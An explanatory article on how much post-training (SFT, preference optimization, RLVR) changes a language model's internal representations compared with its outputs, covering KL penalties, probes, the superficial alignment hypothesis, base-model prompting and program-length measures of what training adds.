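# How much post-training alters a language model's internal representations compared with its behavior

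## What post-training is and how its effects are measured

Post-training is the part of a language model's training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It follows pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, academic papers and code. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. The post-trained model answers them, declines some requests, keeps a steady tone and, in many recent versions, reasons at length before it replies. Although the two models behave in obviously different ways, researchers who compare their internals often find that most of what the base model had is still there. The explanation for this and its implications depend a good deal on what each researcher measured.

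### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This objective does not specifically reward helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because similar questions follow one another in lists.

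Lambert also has two models complete the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that model, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but developers mask out the prompts, so the model learns to write answers and gets no practice at predicting users' questions. Preference optimization comes next, and it works with pairs of responses, one better than the other. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on people's comparisons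 and then adjust the language model to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the same model before this stage. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. By choosing β, developers partly decide in advance how far post-training moves the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a reward model, by training directly on the pairs.

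Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the newest of the common methods. The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or code with tests, and a program scores the attempts. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a widely used algorithm in which the model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm rates each response as good or bad relative to the others.

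*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretraining data contained about 5.9 trillion tokens. On a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, base training of the larger model took about 47 days, and post-training of its first reasoning version took about nine. For DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, post-training used about 5% of the compute by Lambert's count. Post-training was a small part of the total in both cases, but its share is growing. The Olmo team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and Lambert expects the growth to continue.

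The boundary between base training and post-training is also blurred. Late in base training, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Because a base model like this has already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text, comparing it with its post-trained version may understate how much assistant training changes a model that has never seen any.

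Every post-training stage formats the model's text in a fixed layout called the chat template. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a label gives its role: system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person, and assistant for the model. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes until it produces the marker that closes the turn. A base model learns little about these markers from ordinary web text, so they acquire most of their function during post-training.

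### What a representation is

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains to readers from psychology how a language model produces a reply. The network has several dozen layers, and each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token position in the prompt. A mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but never from later ones. The model produces its reply from the last layer's vector at the last position. If a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can therefore reach the reply only through the positions after the text, which include the template's special tokens.

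At each position, the layers share one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. A representation is the vector of activations at a given layer and position. At the very end, the model turns the final vector into probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, write this step as

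p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

where f(x) is the final vector for the text x, g(y) is a vector that the model keeps for each possible next token y, and the sum runs over all the tokens y′ in the vocabulary. The better the two vectors line up, the more probable the token.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. To find one for truth, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, average the vectors for a set of true statements and subtract the average for a set of false ones. The result is a direction from "false" toward "true". A new statement's position along this direction gives a guess about whether the model treats the statement as true. A simple classifier on activations, like this one, is called a probe.

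A sparse dictionary is an algorithm that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large set. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require the researcher to pick a concept first. The directions are called features, and each tends to represent one concept, which a person still has to identify by reading the texts that activate the feature. A crosscoder is a variant that learns one dictionary for two models at once. It is a main tool of model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after further training.

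### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known early view of what post-training does, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches the model which formats to use with users. If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

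They tested that consequence by training a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and rated them equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4 and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data markedly improved the model's longer conversations.

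Zhou and colleagues' 2023 result is easy to overinterpret, because they judged finished responses, mostly to chat-style requests, and did not examine the model's activations. Lambert objects that a few thousand examples can transform a model's manner and its scores on chat benchmarks without doing the same for harder skills. Later studies, including *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), have tested the superficial alignment hypothesis on such skills. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adds that "knowledge" and "capabilities" never had precise definitions, which let supporters and critics argue about different things. Laubrock reasons that if the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave a model's representations largely intact and change how the model turns them into answers. Testing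 this requires measuring both the representations and the behavior.

### Measuring the inside and the outside

To compare two models' internal representations, researchers count how many features the models share or compare how accurately a probe works in each. They also compute the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In activation patching, they replace some of one model's internal states with another's and observe how the output changes.

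On the outside, the usual measures are task scores, the share of answers that change, and the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. For distributions P and Q this is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

in units called nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

No formula converts a cosine similarity of 0.9 into nats, or a count of shared features into a percentage of changed answers. The claim that a model's representations changed little while its behavior changed a lot therefore has no definite meaning until someone names the measure used for each.

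Even two measures of behavior can rank changes differently. If a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, and post-training swaps the two numbers, the most likely answer changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If post-training instead raises "yes" from 0.60 to 0.95, the most likely answer stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.33 nats, about 400 times as large.

Measures of representations also disagree with each other. A popular one, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models group the same inputs and ignores any rotation of the space. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions change a model's activations, CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with another measure that ignores rotation, but only 0.03 with plain cosine similarity. Plain cosine is close to meaningless for two unrelated models because their coordinates are unrelated.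 A post-trained model inherits its coordinates from its base, so a low cosine between the two may well be informative.

High similarity scores also need to be compared with a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.61 between pairs of trained models and 0.86 between pairs of untrained models with random weights, so similar architecture alone can evidently produce a high score.

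The measured effect of post-training also depends on the text each model reads. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how models internally track their own uncertainty and surprise. It compared a base model reading web text with its post-trained version reading its own replies. The matching vectors had cosines near zero in all 80 layers, and CKA was between 0.2 and 0.5. Much of this difference seems to have come from the text rather than the training, because the vectors were nearly as far apart when the post-trained model was kept fixed and its own replies were swapped for another model's.

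Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, conclude that measuring either behavior or representations cannot, in general, substitute for measuring the other. If two models' outputs clearly differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final output step accounts for the gap. But similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' final vectors need not match at all when their output probabilities are very close, although the vectors do match up to a linear transformation when the probabilities are exactly equal (under a mild condition). Their construction makes both models nearly certain of every answer, then rearranges which groups of inputs are next to each other. Each input stays close to its own answer, so the predictions barely change, but no linear map turns one arrangement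 into the other. However, the proof allows any two models, whereas post-training starts from the base model's own weights, which presumably leaves much less room for such rearrangement.

Representations and behavior often change together. Among the 17 models in *The System Prompt Illusion*, those whose representations changed through more of their depth also tended to vary more in their outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but there were many exceptions.

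### Content, activation and readout

The statement "the representations changed" is ambiguous. For example, a post-trained model might have a direction that represents "this request could hurt someone". If the base model lacks this direction, post-training has changed the content, meaning which concepts the model represents. The base model might instead have the direction but use it mainly for crime reports, and post-training might make it respond to users' requests as well. This changes the concept's activation, meaning when it is active, but not the content. The direction might also exist in both models and respond to the same texts, but the base model continues writing where the post-trained model declines. In that case, post-training has changed the readout, the computation that turns what a model represents into an answer.

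A shared feature dictionary gives evidence mostly about content, and recording one feature's strength on the same texts in both models gives evidence about activation. Readout is harder to measure. Laubrock compares a probe with the model's own answers to the same questions. Where the probe succeeds but the answers are wrong, the information is present and the model is not using it properly. A probe alone cannot show that the model uses the information it finds. G. and Lindsey could easily decode a model's uncertainty from its middle layers, yet pushing the activations along the directions they had found hardly changed how uncertain the outputs were. Patching comes closer to showing use, because researchers change the internal state and then observe what the model does.

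In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is mainly a claim about content, and it allows activation and readout to change. How much they can change matters most when several models are trained from one base model. From a single base, Ettinger and colleagues made an assistant that reasons at length, another that answers directly, and a set of models trained by reinforcement learning alone. If two companies each train an assistant on the same base model, both assistants may well represent the same things about a conversation, such as that the user is frightened or that the instructions conflict. One could still decide to comply and the other to refuse if these representations don't fully determine the choice, but pretraining may already have settled most of it.

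## Why a small internal change can reverse a decision

A decision usually depends on a small part of what a model represents, so a change that is small relative to the whole representation can still reverse the decision. Simple arithmetic can show how two assistants with nearly the same representations could make opposite choices, but not how often training produces such a pair.

### One direction among thousands

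Suppose a model is about to either comply with a request or refuse it. Let h be its representation at the last position of the prompt, and let w be a fixed vector of weights. The simplest readout multiplies the two to get a score, w · h, and converts the score into a probability with the logistic function:

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h))

A positive score favors complying and a negative one favors refusing. When the choice is between two possible next tokens, a language model's last step computes exactly this score, with w equal to the difference between the two tokens' vectors.

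Suppose h has length 100, w has length 0.5, and h's component along w is −4. The score is 0.5 × (−4) = −2, so the model complies with probability 0.12. If that component changes to +4 and the rest of h stays the same, the score becomes +2 and the probability rises to 0.88. The cosine similarity between the old and new h is (100² − 2 × 4²) / 100², or about 0.997, so the two vectors are nearly identical by this measure.

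Post-training could also reverse the decision by changing w and leaving h unchanged. Moving w by 0.04 (8% of its length) in the direction of h takes the score from −2 to +2. The behavior is the same in both cases, so we need probes and patching to find out whether a real model's readout has changed.

Some reversals require a larger internal change. If the component starts at −40, the score is −20 and the model almost never complies. Moving the component to +4 would lower the cosine to 0.90. The change also has to be in the right direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift of length 8 in a random direction typically moves the component along w by about 0.125, which changes the probability of complying by less than one percentage point.

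Post-training changes a model's outputs much more than random weight changes of the same size would. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) compared the effect of each training stage's weight change on next-token probabilities with that of a random change of equal size, using released versions of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and other open models. Long stretches of pretraining had no more effect than random changes, while SFT had about 5 times the effect, RLVR 400 to 1,500 times, and DPO roughly 400 to 23,000 times. The DPO stages changed the weights by a thousandth of their norm or less. SFT changed them by about 15%, so its total effect on the outputs may well be larger despite its lower ratio. In controlled SFT and DPO runs with the standard losses, the ratio fell as training went on, so the first small steps had the most effect for their size. These results concern changes in weights, and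 a small change in weights does not guarantee a small change in activations.

Common similarity scores such as CKA are poorly suited to detecting a targeted change. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) fitted the best linear readout in two networks for each of a large set of possible tasks, then compared the readouts' outputs. They proved that CKA is the average agreement over all the tasks, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Agreement on the worst task can be low even when the average is high. Deciding whether to refuse a request is one task among very many, so a high CKA is weak evidence that two networks agree on it.

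### What a KL penalty allows

The KL penalty used in preference optimization might seem to rule out reversals. With the base model as the starting point, training looks for the distribution p over responses y that maximizes the average reward r(y) minus β · KL(p ‖ p_base). To solve this, define a distribution p* by

p*(y) = p_base(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the objective turns it into −β · KL(p ‖ p*) + β ln Z. The second term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best p is p* itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret p* as a Bayesian update, in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

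The formula gives the reward gap needed to reverse a decision. Suppose the base model complies 2% of the time and training must raise that to 90%. The odds of complying have to rise from 1:49 to 9:1, a factor of 441. Since the formula multiplies the odds by exp(reward gap / β), the reward for complying must exceed the reward for refusing by β ln 441, or about 6.1β. If β is 0.1, a gap of about 0.61 is enough.

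The resulting KL divergence from the base model is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.02) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.98), or about 3.2 nats. The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum over its tokens, so if the model's first word determines the decision, that token accounts for all 3.2 nats. Averaged over a 500-token response, the divergence is only 0.006 nats per token. Any average KL between a real base model and its chat version can likewise be small even when the two differ greatly at the tokens that determine a decision.

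The penalty does restrict training in one way. Because the formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, and one that starts at 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward gap of about 48β to reach 90%. DPO has the same restriction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that DPO solves the same formula for the reward, which becomes β ln( p(y) / p_base(y) ) plus a constant. The constant cancels when DPO compares two responses, so DPO needs no separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that this implied reward is undefined where the base probability is zero and unreliable where it is very small.

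*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the KL penalty keeps the best achievable accuracy below 100%. How far below depends heavily on β, the weight of the penalty. If the base model is right 2% of the time, the maximum is 99.8% for β = 0.1 but only 5% for β = 1.

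### Training without the penalty

SFT has no KL penalty, and some developers have removed it from reinforcement learning as well. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Ettinger and colleagues removed it for Olmo 3, calling this common practice, and reported that doing so caused neither over-optimization nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, because its developers found that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

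In theory, removing the penalty should have drastic effects. The best distribution then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want. What developers see in practice is milder and less consistent:

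- *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that responses keep getting less varied without the penalty. With it, variety survives at some cost in training accuracy, and if the base model is weak, the penalty can hold back learning.
- In *APO* (2025), a study of models that also process images, training without the penalty brought faster gains on reasoning problems. It was also less stable and led to worse scores on general benchmarks.
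- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a common algorithm collapsed without the penalty when the reward came only at the end of a task, with errors increasing as training went on. Those models were trained from scratch, however, and the penalty tied them to their own recent versions, so the result may not carry over to a pretrained model.

The DAPO team saw a similar loss of variety in its early runs with standard algorithms, where responses to the same question became nearly identical. To remedy this, the team loosened a different constraint, the limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one update. The limit is usually 20% of the token's current probability, so a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Raising it to 28% let the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more with each update.

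Reinforcement learning may also keep a model near its base version without a penalty for moving away, because it trains on the model's own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, this training converges to whichever fully correct distribution is closest to the starting model in KL divergence. SFT's example responses can pull the model arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's milder side effects to training on the model's own attempts, not to the penalty.

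This seems to conflict with the loss of variety, since the closest correct distribution would keep the base model's proportions among correct answers. One difference is that Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem assumes that the network can represent a fully correct distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can't. If the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak, even a slight gain in correctness then outweighs closeness to that model, and training drifts toward a narrow set of safe answers.

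Even without the penalty, reinforcement learning can leave a model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged at most positions in a text. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR, using texts written by the trained version in each comparison. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the version trained with SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. Where they did differ, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL.

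### How differences compound over a text

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. If two models have a 1% chance of picking different tokens at each position, independently of other positions, the chance that their texts are still identical after 300 tokens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74% after 300 tokens but only 14% after 2,000, and reasoning models often write more than that. These figures are only rough because real disagreements are not independent. Once the texts differ, the models have different inputs, so the similarity of their representations on identical input is a much weaker guide to what they will do next.

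A single model can produce different text from the same prompt. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests they process in the same batch, and when the top two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent these flips by training a model to keep its top two scores further apart. The training made flips rarer but did not eliminate them, and large margins reduced accuracy. The median gap between the top two scores at the remaining flips was 0.125, or odds of about 53 to 47. A comparison of two models' texts therefore needs a baseline for how often one model's output differs between runs on the same prompt.

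The Qwen team tested whether differences in wording affected the outcome by mixing tokens from the two models on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The base model wrote the solutions, but the SimpleRL version supplied the token wherever the models' probabilities clearly diverged. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. In the opposite experiment, inserting about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%. Many of the substituted tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

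Accuracy changed gradually with the number of replacements, so no single token was responsible. Some choices, such as whether to refuse, may well depend on fewer tokens than a long solution does, but the experiment included only problems with checkable answers.

### Shared representations leave choices open

Now take n situations with representations h₁ to hₙ, and suppose that they are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any list of scores s₁ to sₙ there is a readout w that produces exactly those scores. To find it, make the representations the rows of a matrix H. Because the rows are independent, H Hᵀ has an inverse, and

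w = Hᵀ (H Hᵀ)⁻¹ s

satisfies H w = s. For ten such situations there are 1,024 possible patterns of complying and refusing, and each has a readout that produces it from the same ten representations. This is underdetermination in its plainest form: two assistants could agree on everything they represent about these situations and disagree on what to do in all ten.

Linear independence is a real restriction, though. A model whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 independent ones, and users bring it far more situations than that. Dependence can also arise among just a few. Suppose a model represents that the user is frightened as one direction and that the instructions conflict as another, and simply adds the two when both are true. The scores then add up in the same way:

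s(both) = s(frightened) + s(conflict) − s(neither)

A linear readout can't make a model comply when exactly one of two conditions is true and refuse otherwise. Suppose a positive score means comply and a negative score means refuse. The score when both conditions are true equals the sum of the scores for each condition alone, minus the score when neither is true. That is two positive numbers minus a negative one, so the result is positive and the model would comply when it should refuse. A real model might still make this distinction, because its layers are nonlinear and could form a separate direction for the combination. That would change the model's representations as well as how it reads them.

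Similar situations are hard to score differently in practice, even when their representations are linearly independent, because the representations are nearly parallel. To give two situations scores of +2 and −2, the readout vector w must have a length of at least 4 divided by the distance between their representations. If both representations have length 100, that minimum is 0.28 at a cosine of 0.99 and 2.8 at a cosine of 0.9999. Giving both situations a score of +2 takes a w of length 0.02 in either case. A longer w also makes the scores more sensitive to small changes in the representations. When w has length 2.8, a 1% change in a representation can move its score by 2.8, which is enough to reverse the choice.

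Training may not find a readout that separates two situations, even if one exists. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which the representations are fixed and perpendicular and only the readout learns. The first training step then changes the scores in each situation in proportion to how much the desired answers for that situation have changed, with no effect on the others. When two representations are nearly parallel, however, training on one situation also changes the score of the other. Each step adds a multiple of the first situation's representation to the readout's weights, w, so at a cosine of 0.99 the other score moves 99% as far. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, also favor readouts that treat the two situations alike. Developers can still separate them with enough examples of both, but they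 have to know that the distinction matters.

If two companies train the same base model on different examples, their assistants could easily disagree about the situations those examples cover. In a situation neither company included, each assistant's choice depends on the weights it inherited from the base model, which are the same for both, and on how its training on other examples generalizes, which may differ.

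## How far outputs move, and how cheaply the move can be reproduced

Most of the early evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from outputs alone. Some researchers compared the next-token probabilities of a base model and its post-trained version. Others looked for an easy way to make the base model give the same answers, reasoning that post-training can't have added much if its effects are so easy to reproduce.

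### Where the outputs differ

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how often a base model and its post-trained version favor the same next token. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar for two other pairs, in which the post-trained model had been trained with SFT alone.

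The tokens that the base model ranked low mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The base model would usually have produced the words that carried an answer's facts anyway.

This count overstates how closely the base model matches the chat model, because at every position the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote. On its own, it would soon produce a different text, because disagreements compound. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are also easy for any competent model to predict, so agreement on them is little evidence of what post-training changed.

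The disagreements are concentrated near the start of the response. Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the models shrinks as an answer goes on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same for harmful requests. They paired 330 such requests with harmful answers from another model and computed the divergence at each token of those answers. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, it was far higher in the first few tokens than later. The average divergence over a response can therefore be small even when the decision to comply or refuse has reversed.

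Refusals are also very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases. The base model rarely began a refusal but could continue one. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%.

Qi and colleagues think the training methods explain why the change is concentrated in the first few tokens. SFT examples rarely show an assistant that starts to comply and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never goes on to comply, so training rarely corrects its later tokens.

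Reasoning models show a similar but looser pattern. In *Sparse but Critical*, the divergence between Qwen2.5-32B and its RLVR versions was highest at the start of a solution and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions also had sharp divergences in the middle. SFT on the same base model raised the divergence throughout the response.

The Qwen team's data also suggest that the changed tokens affect more than style. "The" was among the most common words at high-divergence positions, although the models agreed at most of its occurrences. Whether they diverged depended on where the word fell in the reasoning, and the team's token swaps had already shown that a few dozen ordinary-looking words could determine whether a solution succeeded.

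### Prompting a base model to answer like an assistant

If post-training mostly changes openings and manner, a prompt might be able to make the same changes. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example exchanges. OpenAI models then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the helpfulness, factuality, safety and other qualities of answers to 1,000 requests. The prompt raised Llama-2-7B's average from 2.90 to 4.33, while its chat version averaged 4.47. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored slightly higher with URIAL than their official post-trained versions did.

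Those two models were exceptions. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tests URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The prompted models were competitive on the first turn, but all except Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B fell short of their official post-trained versions. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation.

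Two models can also earn the same rating with quite different answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether a base model could reproduce the answers its post-trained version wrote to 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information.

Lake and colleagues scored similarity by reducing each response to its set of distinct word stems, then dividing the number of stems two responses shared by the number that appeared in either. Two responses with 100 stems each that have 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to the same question had an average similarity to one another of 0.34 on the open-ended requests and 0.36 on the controversial questions, so we could hardly expect a base model's answers to match them more closely. For each question, they sampled the base model five times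 and kept the best match.

The base model received increasing amounts of help. The simplest prompt was URIAL with its human-written answers. Other prompts used the chat model's answers as examples, and some of these included example questions similar to the one being asked. The prompt with the most help also included GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked. With this help, the base model reached 0.33 on the open-ended requests and 0.31 on the controversial questions.

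Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training selects from the base model's existing abilities without extending them. They provide good evidence that a base model can write the chat model's answer when a summary in the prompt tells it what to say. Their evidence that the base model would give that answer without such help is much weaker, because the summary already contains the content and often the stance. They also favor the base model by comparing the best of its five samples with the chat model's average.

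On the controversial questions, Llama 2 without post-training mostly answered "yes" or "no", and different samples could take different sides. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so more consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where the range of views appears across many answers, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range. Post-training changed what the model tended to say, although the base model could already produce almost everything the chat model said.

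### Changing only the last layer

A prompt affects a model's internal states as well as its output, since every later position can draw on it. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) prevented changes to internal states by freezing everything before the output step. In the formula for that step, f(x) stayed fixed and only the token vectors g(y) could change. They trained these vectors to imitate the chat model's next-token probabilities, and defined superficial knowledge as whatever changing the vectors could capture.

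| Model and test | Base model | New output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, math problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, math problems solved | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Llama-2-13B, harmful answers | 80% | 0% | 0% |

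Across the two models, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain in math and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It recovered less of the math gain in Mistral-7B (5.3 of 21.6 percentage points, or 25%) and in a small Qwen model (3.2 of 8.5 points, or 38%).

The harmful-answer results show that two models can share representations and still behave differently. On any given text, the modified model has exactly the same representations as the base model, yet one complies with most of the harmful requests and the other with none. Chen and colleagues built this case deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary post-training works the same way. The test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored the same as the one that complied with none.

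Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and to combining information from different parts of the text. The new layer's mistakes in math suggest the same. In one problem, it copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and got every intermediate cost right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. In another problem, about a runner who does three sprints three times a week, the new layer left out the second "three". The KL measurements also fit this explanation, since the new layer brought the divergence from the chat model close to zero in the first ten or so tokens, but not later.

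However, the location of a change is a questionable test of whether it is superficial. Llama-2-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, so a change confined to that layer could still contain a great deal of information, while a much smaller change to an earlier layer would automatically count as not superficial.

### The shortest program that reaches a given score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the amount of information a change requires, wherever in the model it takes effect. They start with a task T, such as grade-school math problems, and a target score δ, such as 90% correct. The task's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

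C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that did this from scratch would need to contain everything required to read English, plan a solution and calculate, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can use a pretrained model's weights, θ, without counting them toward its length, the task has a second complexity, C(T, δ | θ). The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, the first complexity is large and the second is small.

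No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways:

- The program stores a compressed prompt, with examples and sometimes instructions, and places it before each question.
- The program stores compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers anything.
- The program stores a small set of extra weights, already trained, and attaches them to the model.

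Program length included the Python script and whatever it stored, but not standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, stored examples among medium-length ones, and extra weights among the longest. In these terms, URIAL, LIMA's 1,000 examples and small trained adapters are different ways of looking for a short program that gets good results.

On their own, none of the three pretrained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

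For the smaller Olmo 3 7B, they repeated the search at different points in training. With random weights, the best program they found solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems. With the pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, but it required a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase", the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%, with a program of about 3 megabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved either score.

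A program only kilobytes long can be enough because it just has to select a behavior that the model's weights already encode how to carry out. With n bits, a program can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives. If a model can already both comply and refuse, specifying which it should do takes one bit, plus the code to put the choice into effect. Stored text also takes few bits, because the program compresses it using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit.

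In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K by training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well. One plausible reason is that SFT also trains the model to reproduce the wording of the example answers, most of which doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

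A short program may still take a lot of resources to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, but they used a dataset of 395,000 examples to produce the extra weights for math. A short program also doesn't imply a small difference in behavior. Two developers could give the same base model opposite policies on a whole class of requests with programs that might differ by only a few bytes.

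Post-training shortened the program needed for a top score about 500-fold on GSM8K and 2,500-fold on IFEval. This suggests that post-training stored most of the program in the weights. The base model needed a long specification of what to do to reach a high score, and the post-trained model does nearly the same thing by default.

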